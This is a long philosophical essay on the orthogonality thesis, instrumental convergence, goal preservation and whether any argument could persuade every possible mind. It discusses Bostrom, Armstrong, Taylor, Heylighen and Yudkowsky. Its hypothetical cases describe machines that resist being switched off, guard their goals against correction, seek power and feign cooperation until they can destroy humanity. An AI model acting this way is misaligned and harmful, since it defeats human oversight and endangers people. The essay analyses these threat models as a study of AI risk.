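A realist who could answer Street would resolve both complaints. If humans had evolved to approve of killing a rival's children, they would have been mistaken, and caring for children would still have been good. The third-factor accounts support this conclusion only if we already grant that survival or pleasure is good. On Joyce's view, the parent's belief that they *ought* to care for the child is unjustified until someone finds support for it that does not come from our evolved convictions.

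Street and Yudkowsky both let the parent justify the value by appealing to other things the parent cares about. They disagree about humans who might have evolved like lions. Street accepts that different things would have been valuable to such people. Yudkowsky holds that killing the children would still have been wrong, because "wrong" is our word and refers to our standard, though the lion-like people would have had their own word for expressing approval of it. Neither offers the parent a justification that the paperclip machine would have any reason to act on.

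## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the paperclip machine need not come to care about children as it grows more intelligent. It still might, even if no philosopher can give it a reason to. People who learn more sometimes find their old ambitions petty, and a mind far cleverer than ours might find paperclips petty too.

### Intelligence as skill with means

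Bostrom's thesis is that an agent could have nearly any combination of intelligence level and terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about which ends to have. Derek Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Such a man might be irrational without being unintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

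This narrow definition of intelligence suits Bostrom's purpose, which was to predict what powerful systems would do. One could object that he wins the argument by leaving wisdom out of the definition, but a machine's power over us doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, makes this point with the example of a machine that can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical shells that capture a star's whole output of energy.

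Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complex goal, or the processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult each time. He then restricts the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

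If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, nothing a machine learned would by itself give it a new terminal goal. Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate. Or it might work so differently from a human that it had nothing corresponding to our beliefs and desires, so a theory about how the two are connected would not apply to it. The first reason supports the thesis less well than the other two, because a machine whose standing desire outweighs its moral motives still has mixed motives, whereas the paperclip machine is supposed to be indifferent.

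### Three claims about one machine

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the paperclip maximizer to a paper that Bostrom published in 2003. In the usual story, engineers tell a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach, including the engineers, into paperclips. The story illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast. The goal has to be so trivial that nobody would think the machine's intelligence had led it there. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

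People who argue about orthogonality often move between three claims that need different evidence. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent mind that wants only paperclips could exist. A single example would prove it, and Arbital supports it by pointing to the number of possible minds. If a mind is a program a million bits long, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates. But the number of candidates makes no difference if something about intelligence rules out such a goal, just as no triangle has four sides even though there are infinitely many triangles.

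The no-extra-difficulty claim, which Arbital calls the strong form of the thesis, is that such a mind need not be any more complicated or defective than its goal requires. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble figuring out how to find steel and build factories, and we would remember to keep eating. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be for the money. The claim does not cover goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

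Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, reads the strong form as a statement about the length of programs:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant.

Length matters because shorter programs are easier to find by chance. If someone wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, every additional bit would halve the chance of producing a given program. Suppose a paperclip maximizer needed 20 bits of special wiring, beyond the description of its goal, to stop it from losing interest in paperclips. It would then be about a million times rarer (2^20) than the strong form implies. It would still be possible, so the possibility claim can be true while the no-extra-difficulty claim is false.

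The prediction claim is that the minds we actually get could end up with any goal at all. Arbital's entry expressly leaves open what human researchers will want to build. Yet warnings about artificial intelligence often depend on something close to the prediction claim. In the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, one reader complains that the possibility claim is trivially true, but that people who use the thesis tend to imagine a dim machine that picks up a silly goal and keeps it while becoming hyper-intelligent. Whether that would happen depends on how people train machines and on what happens to goals as minds improve, not just on whether a paperclip maximizer is possible.

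### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong asks what would have to be true if no highly intelligent agent could have some goal, G. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that seeks reward as effectively as possible. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal we give it, so it seems compatible with any goal whose success we can measure. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but Armstrong imagines a being like it that wants G and tries to design an agent that could run in our world and pursue G. If the being could succeed, such an agent is possible, even though nobody could build the being itself.

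Anyone who denies this must hold that the designer would fail, that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years and enormous resources on the same project, and that no training or evolution could ever produce an agent of this kind. Armstrong admits that these consequences all follow from the denial. They show how much the denial commits someone to, but they are not independent evidence against it.

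AIXI is also a limited example of an agent that can have any goal. Arbital notes that a computable variant of AIXI can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make it care about diamonds in the world. If such a machine could seize control of its signal, it would no longer have a reason to pursue diamonds or paperclips.

For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong begins with the goals that humans already have, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. A machine could have any goal that a person has ever had, for example by running a digital copy of that person's brain. He extends the range by noting that people will pursue almost anything as an instrumental goal. Someone with a gun to their head will fill in forms or push buttons in any order. A machine could work the same way for any goal G, with a simple part that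 measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the machine when progress is slow, so that the machine as a whole would work towards G.

It is less clear whether the combined machine would have G as a terminal goal. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that makes ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. By that test, the combined machine has G as a goal. But the part that does the thinking wants only to avoid punishment, as the gunman's victim does. If a terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, the construction shows that great intelligence can serve any goal, which is a little less than Armstrong needs. He suggests that a human-like victim would soon adopt the gunman's goals as its own.

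His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose the Oracle is connected to a machine of human ability whose goal is G. The lesser machine could query the Oracle about each of its options and pick the one that best promotes G, so the pair would act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who rejects this argument has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would stop answering accurately when someone used it for the wrong purpose. That seems implausible, but Heylighen's view of intelligence comes close to it.

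Armstrong also argues against convergence, the idea that every superintelligence humans designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. If the designers suspected that the machine would drift away from their own goals, they would do everything they could to prevent it. For convergence to be true, they would have to fail every time. He also quotes someone who asked online how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

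These arguments strongly support the possibility claim, at least for agents that could exist in theory. For agents that humans could build, Armstrong says he has made the thesis more likely but has not proved it. His arguments give less support to the no-extra-difficulty claim, because the strong form is supposed to make contraptions like a machine with a gunman inside it unnecessary. They do not address the prediction claim. He expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he concludes only that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers easily take him to mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation, when he has argued only that few pairings are impossible. It also objects that he defends too weak a claim, because most superintelligences might converge in their goals even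 if some did not have to.

### Whether it would see that paperclips are pointless

A moral realist can argue that Armstrong's designer might fail. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus and logic, even though it could not observe numbers or logical truths. If there are also moral truths, a mind that reasons so well about abstract matters should discover them too. It would be odd for such a mind to understand everything except that its own goal is worthless. It would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would change its goal.

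The moral realist's argument requires the machine to discover moral truths and then be moved by them, and both are doubtful. A mistake in calculus would make its factories fall down, but overlooking the value of happiness would damage nothing it cared about. It would need to know what humans *believe* about happiness to predict them, but it could learn this without finding out whether those beliefs are true. The realist may answer that a mind able to go far beyond its needs in mathematics would almost inevitably do so in ethics too. Nobody knows enough about very intelligent minds to rule this out, but the machine would then have only an opportunity to discover moral truths, since its goals would not require it to.

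Some people hold that anyone who really understands what is right must be motivated to do it. Arbital calls the version that covers every possible mind "universalist moral internalism" and acknowledges that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its supporters can insist that the paperclip machine does not truly understand goodness. But, as Bostrom said of a machine that lacks the faculty for grasping moral facts, this need not make it any less powerful. It could still predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about goodness. To refute the possibility claim, the realist has to show that this lack of understanding would make the machine less capable. The machine's success would not show that morality is an illusion either, because it chooses actions by how many paperclips they will produce, without evaluating whether paperclips are worth having.

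### Why a mind would guard its goal

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer would stay one by comparing it to Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he foresees that he would go on to murder, and he is against murder now. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would refuse to become humane for a similar reason. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it rewrites itself to care about people. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it prefers the one with a million paperclips, even if it has no fear of change or attachment to its own identity.

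Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and lists several exceptions. Suppose a steel supplier deals only with machines that value keeping promises for its own sake, and can inspect their code to check. The machine may then make more paperclips by acquiring that value. An agent might also have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate, or might drop a part of its goal that takes more memory than it is worth. People sometimes decide to have a child expecting it to change what they care about. They may not particularly like children, but they expect to love their own child for its own sake.

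Goal-content integrity is therefore a tendency with exceptions. It also assumes that an agent knows its goals and can foresee what would change them. A machine that did not know its goals well could lose them without choosing to.

Guarding one's goal is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help with almost any terminal goal, so agents that want very different things may behave alike. Most of them will be more likely to achieve their goals if they continue to exist, reason better, and have better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, but it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It might keep gathering resources to check again if there was nothing it would rather do.

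*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers the claim that agents with most possible goals tend by default to seek power, provided that they are good at choosing means. The paper argues that if such a tendency exists, then before releasing a machine we should not be extremely confident that it will not seek power. This conclusion is modest and does not depend on knowing the machine's terminal goal.

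### Rivals and the love of intelligence

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that no argument compels every mind. It disputes only that a mind that reflects on itself, improves itself and has rivals would keep a crude goal left over from its training. The essay follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks selection leads agents to want self-preservation, resource acquisition and greater capability as ends, not merely as means. On this view, the winners of a long competition would want intelligence for its own sake.

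The argument is that a paperclip goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human concept, so whenever the machine revises its understanding of physics, it has to work out again what counts as one. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while its rivals accept them. Suppose an agent that values intelligence increases its resources by 10 per cent in each period, and these disadvantages limit the paperclip machine to 9 per cent. If they start out equal, the agent that values intelligence has about two and a half times as much after 100 periods and nearly a hundred times as much after 500.

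But the burden may be much smaller than this, or there may be none. The paperclip machine can put off making paperclips and do science for as long as science will lead to more paperclips later. Critics often think it would lose because it lacks curiosity. Arbital replies that if we can see how open-ended research would help it, a machine that plans better than we do can see that too. The essay grants that curiosity can show up in behaviour without being a terminal goal, but doubts that such a motive would hold up as well when the unexpected happened. That may be true of a machine that studied only what it already knew to be useful, but one that had noticed how often seemingly useless knowledge turns out to be useful would have reason to study more widely.

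Competition also has to last long enough for a small difference to matter. At the growth rates above, a paperclip machine that began with a thousand times its rival's resources would stay ahead for about 750 periods, and could use that time to get rid of the rival. The author calls this the real crux, and answers that a machine without rivals would still have to keep thinking, because it would need to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. It would need intelligence for all of this, but it could do just as well by wanting intelligence for the sake of paperclips.

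It is also doubtful that selection favours intelligence as consistently as the argument requires. One reader pointed to ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings. Artificial agents that could copy themselves with almost no resources, and take useful mechanisms from one another, might overwhelm very clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply was that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply limits the argument to agents that are trying to control everything, which most creatures produced by selection are not. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

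The essay's evidence from human beings is better. Our ancestors' urge to see the next valley has become an urge to map the early universe, and some people now care about chess enough to ruin their lives over it. The goals that selection gave us extended to new objects once we could think about them. This counts against the assumption that a machine's goal will stay fixed as its mind grows. It is weaker evidence for convergence on intelligence, since people have used their greater powers for many different ends, and many very clever people still care most about their families.

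The author also lists findings that would count against this view, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, and agents with rigid, narrow targets that routinely beat agents that seek intelligence. Whether such things happen in practice can't be settled by a thought experiment about a possible paperclip maximizer.

### Goals that depend on a picture of the world

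Goals and knowledge may be harder to separate than a graph with two axes suggests. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it cannot want a job, because it has no concept of a job. Similarly, Taylor says that animals whose brains are too simple for social life are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't love mathematical beauty. Selection also works on goals and knowledge together. An animal that lives on berries needs to distinguish ripe ones from poisonous ones, but it has little use for distinctions that don't affect anything it wants.

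So the minds we find in nature are far from randomly scattered across Bostrom's graph, and the same is probably true of minds produced by training. None of this refutes the possibility claim. Bostrom already allowed that a simple system might be unable to hold a complex goal, and Armstrong's restricted version concerns only highly intelligent agents.

Taylor's more serious difficulty arises when an intelligent agent changes its mind about what the world contains. Suppose someone with a map of a house discovers that the house has more rooms than they thought, connected in different ways. They can't lay the old map over a corrected one without stretching it somewhere. Taylor thinks physics changed like this when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. An agent that expressed its goal in terms of the old map has to translate the goal, and there may be several ways to do so. For example, a paperclip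 machine that learned to bend chains of single atoms would have to decide whether those were paperclips. One might tell it to choose the translation that distorts the old goal least, but that requires a way to measure distortion. Taylor suspects that choosing a measure is a matter of preference, which reasoning alone can't settle.

She concludes that minds do not divide neatly into values that stay the same and beliefs that improve. Values are "oblique" to intelligence, neither independent of it nor fixed by it. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, where growing intelligence brings every agent to the same goals, partly because something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent. She suspects that the truth is nearer to diagonality than to orthogonality, but admits that it is unclear what "nearer" would mean.

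One reader answered that the weak thesis survives, because an agent that already had a fairly accurate picture of the world could in principle keep any coherent goal stated in terms of that picture, however intelligent it became. This seems right, but Taylor still has a good objection to the no-extra-difficulty claim. An agent that has to develop its picture of the world through many revisions may need to do extra work to keep its goal, and may end up with a goal that nobody chose.

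### Too many possibilities to search

Heylighen's more radical objection, in his August 2026 paper, is that intelligence cannot work in the real world without a rich set of values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A language model composing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would face 10^2000 possible answers. Real life has no fixed list of moves, so the number of possibilities is unlimited.

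Living things cope because they never consider most of these possibilities. Inherited vicarious selectors, such as pain and taste, draw their attention to the few things that matter to them. Heylighen thinks an agent that served only a single goal would lose this guidance. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to think about hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would create a rust problem. He thinks it astronomically unlikely that such an agent could become a danger to humanity.

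His numbers show that no agent can examine every possibility, but an agent with a single goal does not have to. Chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat the best human players without searching anything like 10^88 sequences. They estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win and ignore the rest. A paperclip machine would similarly need a way to judge what is relevant to making paperclips, but it would not need to care about people. A machine devoted to human happiness would face just as many possibilities, so their number is not an argument against a paperclip goal in particular.

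Heylighen can fairly answer that chess has fixed rules, and that the only known minds that cope with the open world got their sense of relevance from evolution or from human writing. If there is no other practical way to get it, the easiest minds to build may share many of our values. That would seriously weaken the no-extra-difficulty claim and make Armstrong's Oracle harder to build than he supposes. But it would not rule out a mind whose sense of relevance served only the goal of making paperclips.

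He thinks language models are already minds of the kind he describes. They learn by predicting human text, in which people mostly approve of decent conduct, so they absorb our values along with our knowledge. He says a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as the raw material. But human text also includes crime novels, and to predict a murderer's next words, a model has to represent the murderer's goals as well as the detective's. A model can predict a value without having it, and only experiments can show which values it acts on.

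Heylighen also argues that these systems have no urge to survive or dominate, because people select them for usefulness rather than survival. He is probably right that they did not inherit such an urge as we did. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on one. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it because failing to would interfere with much else that they want. A machine could resist being switched off for a similar reason. Heylighen replies that no agent could compute all the instrumental goals that might help it. That is true, but an agent would not need to compute them all to notice that it can't finish a task once it is switched off.

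### Predictable goals need not be humane

If the objections from selection are sound, the prediction claim is false, because some goals are much more likely than others in minds that people train or that have to compete, and knowing how a mind came about would help us guess what it wants. Bostrom would not object, since he thinks one could predict a machine's goals from what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the person whose brain it was copied from, if the copying went well and later improvements left the motives intact. So the orthogonality thesis is compatible with the view that all actual values have a history, though it implies that intelligence alone does not determine what those values are.

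*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* warns against assuming that we could live with goals shaped by selection, and says a real superintelligence might be cold and indifferent to whether we survive. An agent that wanted ever more intelligence would have uses for our land, energy and atoms, much as the paperclip machine would. Selection also gave Darwin's bees a conscience that told them to kill their brothers.

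Rivalry might produce something more like fairness among agents that meet repeatedly and have about equal power, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That fairness would not protect anyone too weak to be worth cooperating with. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might help people for years because they maintain its computers, and it could behave just like a machine that cares about them. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would do so at once, without having changed its goal.

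## Why no argument persuades every possible mind

Suppose the people who maintain Bostrom's pi-calculating machine discover that it plans to destroy them, and they try to talk it out of this. They might point out a mistake in its plan or offer it faster computers, and either could work because the machine's goal is to calculate more digits. It would be much harder to persuade it to care about people for their own sake. They could be sure of doing so only if they had a universally compelling argument, which is one that every possible mind would accept.

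In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky holds that no argument on any subject would persuade every possible mind. He counts possible minds, describes how to build one that disagrees, and, in a companion essay published five days later, asks how premises ever lead anyone to a conclusion or an act. Some of these separate arguments are much stronger than others.

### Counting minds

The count comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky had published the day before. He considers only minds that someone could describe in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 such descriptions, which is about 300 billion digits long. Any one of these minds could disprove a claim that all of them do something, or prove a claim that at least one does. Even if only one mind in 10^100 rejected a given argument, the number of minds rejecting it would still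 be about 300 billion digits long.

Like Arbital's count of million-bit programs, this count doesn't show that an exception exists, because a claim can hold in every case, however many there are, if something rules out every exception. One reader pointed out that "every number from one to a trillion is positive" is true despite having a trillion chances to fail. Some claims about minds are similar. For example, no mind in Yudkowsky's collection has memorized two trillion random bits, because its description would be too short to contain them.

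The number of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that every mind would accept an argument, but it doesn't refute someone who has a specific reason to think that every mind would. Nearly all prime numbers are odd, so it is sensible to bet that a randomly chosen prime is odd, but this is no reason to doubt that 2 is even. Someone who thinks an argument is universally compelling has likewise not picked it at random.

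Yudkowsky therefore writes only that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion, and he expects some possible mind to have almost any property that is logically consistent. Someone who believes in a universally compelling argument may deny that a mind could understand the argument and reject it without inconsistency. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later encyclopedia entry, similarly calls a claim about all possible artificial intelligences only "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one.

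The number of possible minds is more useful as a warning that people who feel sure what any mind would do are often imagining what they would do in its place. Yudkowsky thinks two artificial minds could be less alike than a human and a petunia, which at least use the same molecular machine to make fuel for their cells.

### Building a mind that disagrees

Yudkowsky's better argument treats a mind as a physical system. Suppose a machine hears an argument and one of its transistors then outputs +3 volts, meaning that the machine accepts the conclusion. An engineer could build a second machine that is identical except for a little grey man hidden under a trapdoor beneath the transistor. At the crucial moment he climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, meaning that the machine does not accept the conclusion. The grey man is a joke, but a few extra wires could have the same effect, and no law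 of physics forbids them.

An argument that also persuaded the second machine would have to stop the grey man somehow. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the machine, appearing from nowhere and strangling him because the argument is so good. One reader asked what would follow if the blue woman had a legitimate cause and appeared every time. She would then be part of how that machine works, and an engineer could build another machine without her. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

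He thinks people resist this because they picture a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that reads the program and can overrule it. Such a core would let even a badly programmed mind reject its programming once it heard the right argument. He notes that the novelist John C. Wright devoted tens of pages of a trilogy to a morality that must persuade any artificial intelligence. But a computer has no second mind inside it that can overrule the program. Designers could build a machine that reviews its own program, and might want to, but their design would also determine how it conducts the review.

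If the construction works, for every argument there is a possible mind that rejects it. This does not mean that we are likely to meet a mind that rejects a particular argument. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human.

Mike Vassar, who commented on the essay, doubted that the altered copy is a mind. He imagined a copy of himself running on a computer, attached to a device that recognizes speech. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the device resets the copy to the state he was once in after being asked whether the sky was green. The combination presumably answers "no". But Vassar would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it, and the copy never stopped believing that the sky is blue.

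He seems right about this device, and the same objection applies to the grey man, because accepting a conclusion involves more than one transistor. Someone who accepts that a bridge is unsafe stays off it, warns other people, and is surprised to see a lorry cross safely. If the grey man changes only one output, the machine may report that it isn't persuaded and still stay off the bridge. To build a real dissenter, the engineer has to change how the machine reasons, and a machine that reasons badly enough may no longer have beliefs.

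Terminal goals are easier to change, as Armstrong's pairing of an Oracle with a lesser machine suggests. An engineer could take a machine that picks whichever action leads to the most happiness and make it pick whichever leads to the most paperclips instead. The altered machine could still follow an argument for promoting happiness and accept all its factual premises without acting on it. It wouldn't need a trapdoor or a part that overrules the rest. Vassar's objection therefore weakens the construction much more when the argument is about a fact than when it is about what to want.

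### What the Tortoise refused to infer

Yudkowsky's remaining argument goes back to a short dialogue by a mathematician better known for *Alice in Wonderland*. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise put to Achilles a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

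(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. They agree that the missing step is

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to accept C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. He then points out that he could accept A, B and C and still fail to see that Z follows, so Achilles writes down a further step:

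(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

Achilles now says that Logic will force the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles writes it in the notebook as E. Months later they have reached about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Achilles mistakenly treats each rule of reasoning as one more premise. However many premises he adds, the Tortoise still has to draw the inference to Z.

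In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this kind of activity a dynamic. The Tortoise lacks the dynamic of coming to believe Y whenever it believes both X and "if X, then Y". A rock lacks it too, and carving more premises on the rock will never supply it, so a mind has to be "already in motion" before anyone can argue with it.

One reader, Ari, objected that the Tortoise could start again by asking for a second dynamic that tells him when to run the first. The reply was that dynamics do things rather than say things. Yudkowsky added to the essay that nobody can write a dynamic on paper, because paper doesn't do anything. A mind that draws the inference doesn't need a second dynamic telling it to do so.

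Another reader observed that the line between telling a mind something and rebuilding it is blurred. A faint signal can give a programmable machine a new dynamic, and one could even give a rock a dynamic by first making it into a machine. People can also learn new ways of reasoning from words, as a child does when taught long division, but the child must already be able to turn instructions into practice. Ari made a similar point, that some computers can run any program and no program can give that ability to a computer that lacks it.

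The Tortoise lacks the mental process that leads from premises to a conclusion, and in humans that process works only some of the time. A person can hold all the premises and never draw the conclusion because they never think of the premises at the same time. One reader knew that *aqua* is Latin for water but hadn't noticed it in "aqueduct".

### Believing that an act is "fuzzle"

Yudkowsky uses an invented word, "fuzzle", to extend the regress from conclusions to actions. Suppose a mind that reasons perfectly well believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it does nothing. To save the toddler, it needs a further dynamic that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part of the mind that produces movement.

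Giving the mind more beliefs does not make it do fuzzle things. Someone might convince it that acting on fuzzle things is itself fuzzle, but this only adds another belief with the same inert label. Someone might even prove to it that minds which do fuzzle things are more fuzzle than minds which don't, but this would affect only a mind that already rewrites itself to become more fuzzle.

Replacing "fuzzle" with "right" gives something close to Hume's view that a belief alone never moves anyone. Moral internalists would have to say that the mind beside the tracks doesn't truly understand "right", as they say of the paperclip machine.

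A commenter who posted as "Unknown" thought that the same brain machinery judges both that murder is wrong and that six times seven is 42. They inferred that a machine able to reason about facts could reason about ethics without any special programming. Another commenter, Prase, replied that the machine would need some ethical assumptions to start from, and that equally intelligent machines given opposite assumptions would reach opposite conclusions. Even a machine that reached all the right conclusions might treat them as the mind beside the tracks treats "fuzzle".

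One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that moral arguments move people because upbringing teaches them to use the word "right" for things they are already inclined to do. On this account, hearing that something else is right can then move them to do that too.

A mind with no goals would probably not be easier to persuade, even though it has nothing to defend. James Andrix, another commenter, thought that any sufficiently intelligent machine without other goals would adopt the principle that it should improve its ability to think about morality, since this would help with almost any goal it might later choose. That is good advice for someone who wants to choose well, but a machine without goals doesn't want that either, so it would probably do nothing. Andrix partly concedes this when he says that such a machine should be *designed* to think harder, because the designer would then have given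 it a goal.

The regress shows that a mind must have some dynamics before an argument can affect it, but does not by itself show that these dynamics could differ between minds. Perhaps anything that reasons at all must make roughly the kind of inference the Tortoise refused to make. But the "fuzzle" example makes it doubtful that every mind must also be moved by the same labels, because the mind beside the tracks seems to have nothing wrong with its reasoning.

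### Two minds draw from a barrel

Minds can disagree permanently even if they share rules of reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel of red and white balls, and two minds have to estimate how likely the next ball is to be red. Both use Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities. The rule takes a mind's starting probabilities for the hypotheses, called its prior, multiplies each by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

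One mind assumes that every ball had the same unknown chance of being red, and that before the draws this chance was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession. After M red balls and N white ones,

probability of red = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

For four red and one white, this is 5/7. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the result to Thomas Bayes's billiard-ball problem, which shows why it holds. Suppose you roll one ball at random along a table and then five more, and four of the five stop to the left of the first ball and one to the right. The six balls divide the table into seven gaps, and a new ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Five of the gaps are to the left of the first ball, so the chance of landing there is 5/7.

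Yudkowsky's other mind gives a probability of 2/7 for red. Its prior could be certainty that the barrel began with six red and six white balls and that nobody puts drawn balls back. After four red balls and one white ball are drawn, two red and five white remain. The two minds agree on the probability that the first ball is red, but the draws then move their estimates in opposite directions.

| Drawn so far | Chance of red by Laplace's rule | Chance of red if certain of six and six |
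|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 red | 2/3 | 5/11 |
| 2 red | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 3 red | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| 4 red | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 red, 1 white | 5/7 | 2/7 |

Each red ball makes the first mind expect more red and the second expect less, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The draws hardly favour one mind over the other, because before they began, the first mind gave this exact sequence a probability of 1/30 and the second gave it 1/44.

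Other priors stop a mind from learning at all. In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a mind certain that a monkey filled an urn by picking each ball independently, with a 1/4 chance of red. After seeing three reds, or any other sequence, it will still give the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, because on its assumptions one ball carries no information about the next.

Yudkowsky says many philosophers conclude from such examples that Bayesian reasoning is arbitrary, because nobody can force a mind with a different prior to agree. He thinks they are imagining an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", who starts with no assumptions and accepts only what is proved to him. But a mind with no prior and no dynamics could not accept anything, so stripping away every assumption produces something like the rock, not a neutral judge.

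The philosopher John Norton holds that nobody is entitled to a probability by default, and that background facts have to warrant it. On his view, 5/7 is not the natural answer for someone who knows nothing about the barrel. If we learned that a factory packs six balls of each colour into every barrel, the second mind's answer of 2/7 would be the warranted one. Yudkowsky calls the prior behind 2/7 "perhaps" less reasonable, and we can't say much more than that without knowing how the barrel was filled.

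### Mathematics and science too

These arguments apply beyond morality. The grey man can block agreement that two and two make four as easily as agreement that murder is wrong, and Carroll's Tortoise resists a proof in geometry. Yudkowsky intends this generality, and says that validity, rationality and objectivity cannot depend on an argument compelling every physically possible mind.

People nevertheless sometimes cite his essay as a refutation of moral realism. To draw that conclusion, they have to assume that a claim is only an opinion unless some argument for it would persuade every mind. Yudkowsky rejects this assumption. It would also imply that the equality of the two sides of Carroll's triangle is only an opinion, and most people would rather give up the assumption than accept that. The objection therefore doesn't refute moral realism, though realists still have to give a positive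 reason to believe in moral facts.

A method of reasoning can be accurate even if some minds will never adopt it. One reader asked how Yudkowsky could call Bayesian reasoning an engine of accuracy without implying that every mind ought to find it compelling. Accuracy depends on how well a mind's predictions match what happens, such as which balls come out of a barrel, and a listener who rejects a prediction doesn't change which balls come out.

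### Minds that work

Another reader wondered whom Yudkowsky was arguing against, since everyone knows that irrational people exist. This reader said the serious view is that some arguments would persuade any sufficiently *rational* mind. Someone answered that few people claim they can persuade everyone, but most argue as though they could.

Yudkowsky had foreseen part of this reply. He complained that people declare any mind that disagrees with them "by definition" not a mind. The complaint is fair if the definition of a mind includes accepting the argument, because the argument then persuades every mind only trivially. A standard of competence that doesn't require accepting the argument is harder to dismiss. For example, we could say that a mind functions if having a goal makes it more likely to reach that goal. A creature that wants to live but drinks from a cup because it believes the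 cup contains poison fails this test.

Phil Goetz, a commenter, argued that the real world greatly restricts possible minds. A mind that has to look after itself faces more restrictions than one with a keeper, and a mind that has to compete for resources faces more still. He suggested that sufficiently intelligent machines might vary less than humans do. A much later comment, written after the rise of modern machine learning, applies this to beliefs. A machine that can do many tasks needs an accurate model of the world, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue if there is plenty of evidence for it.

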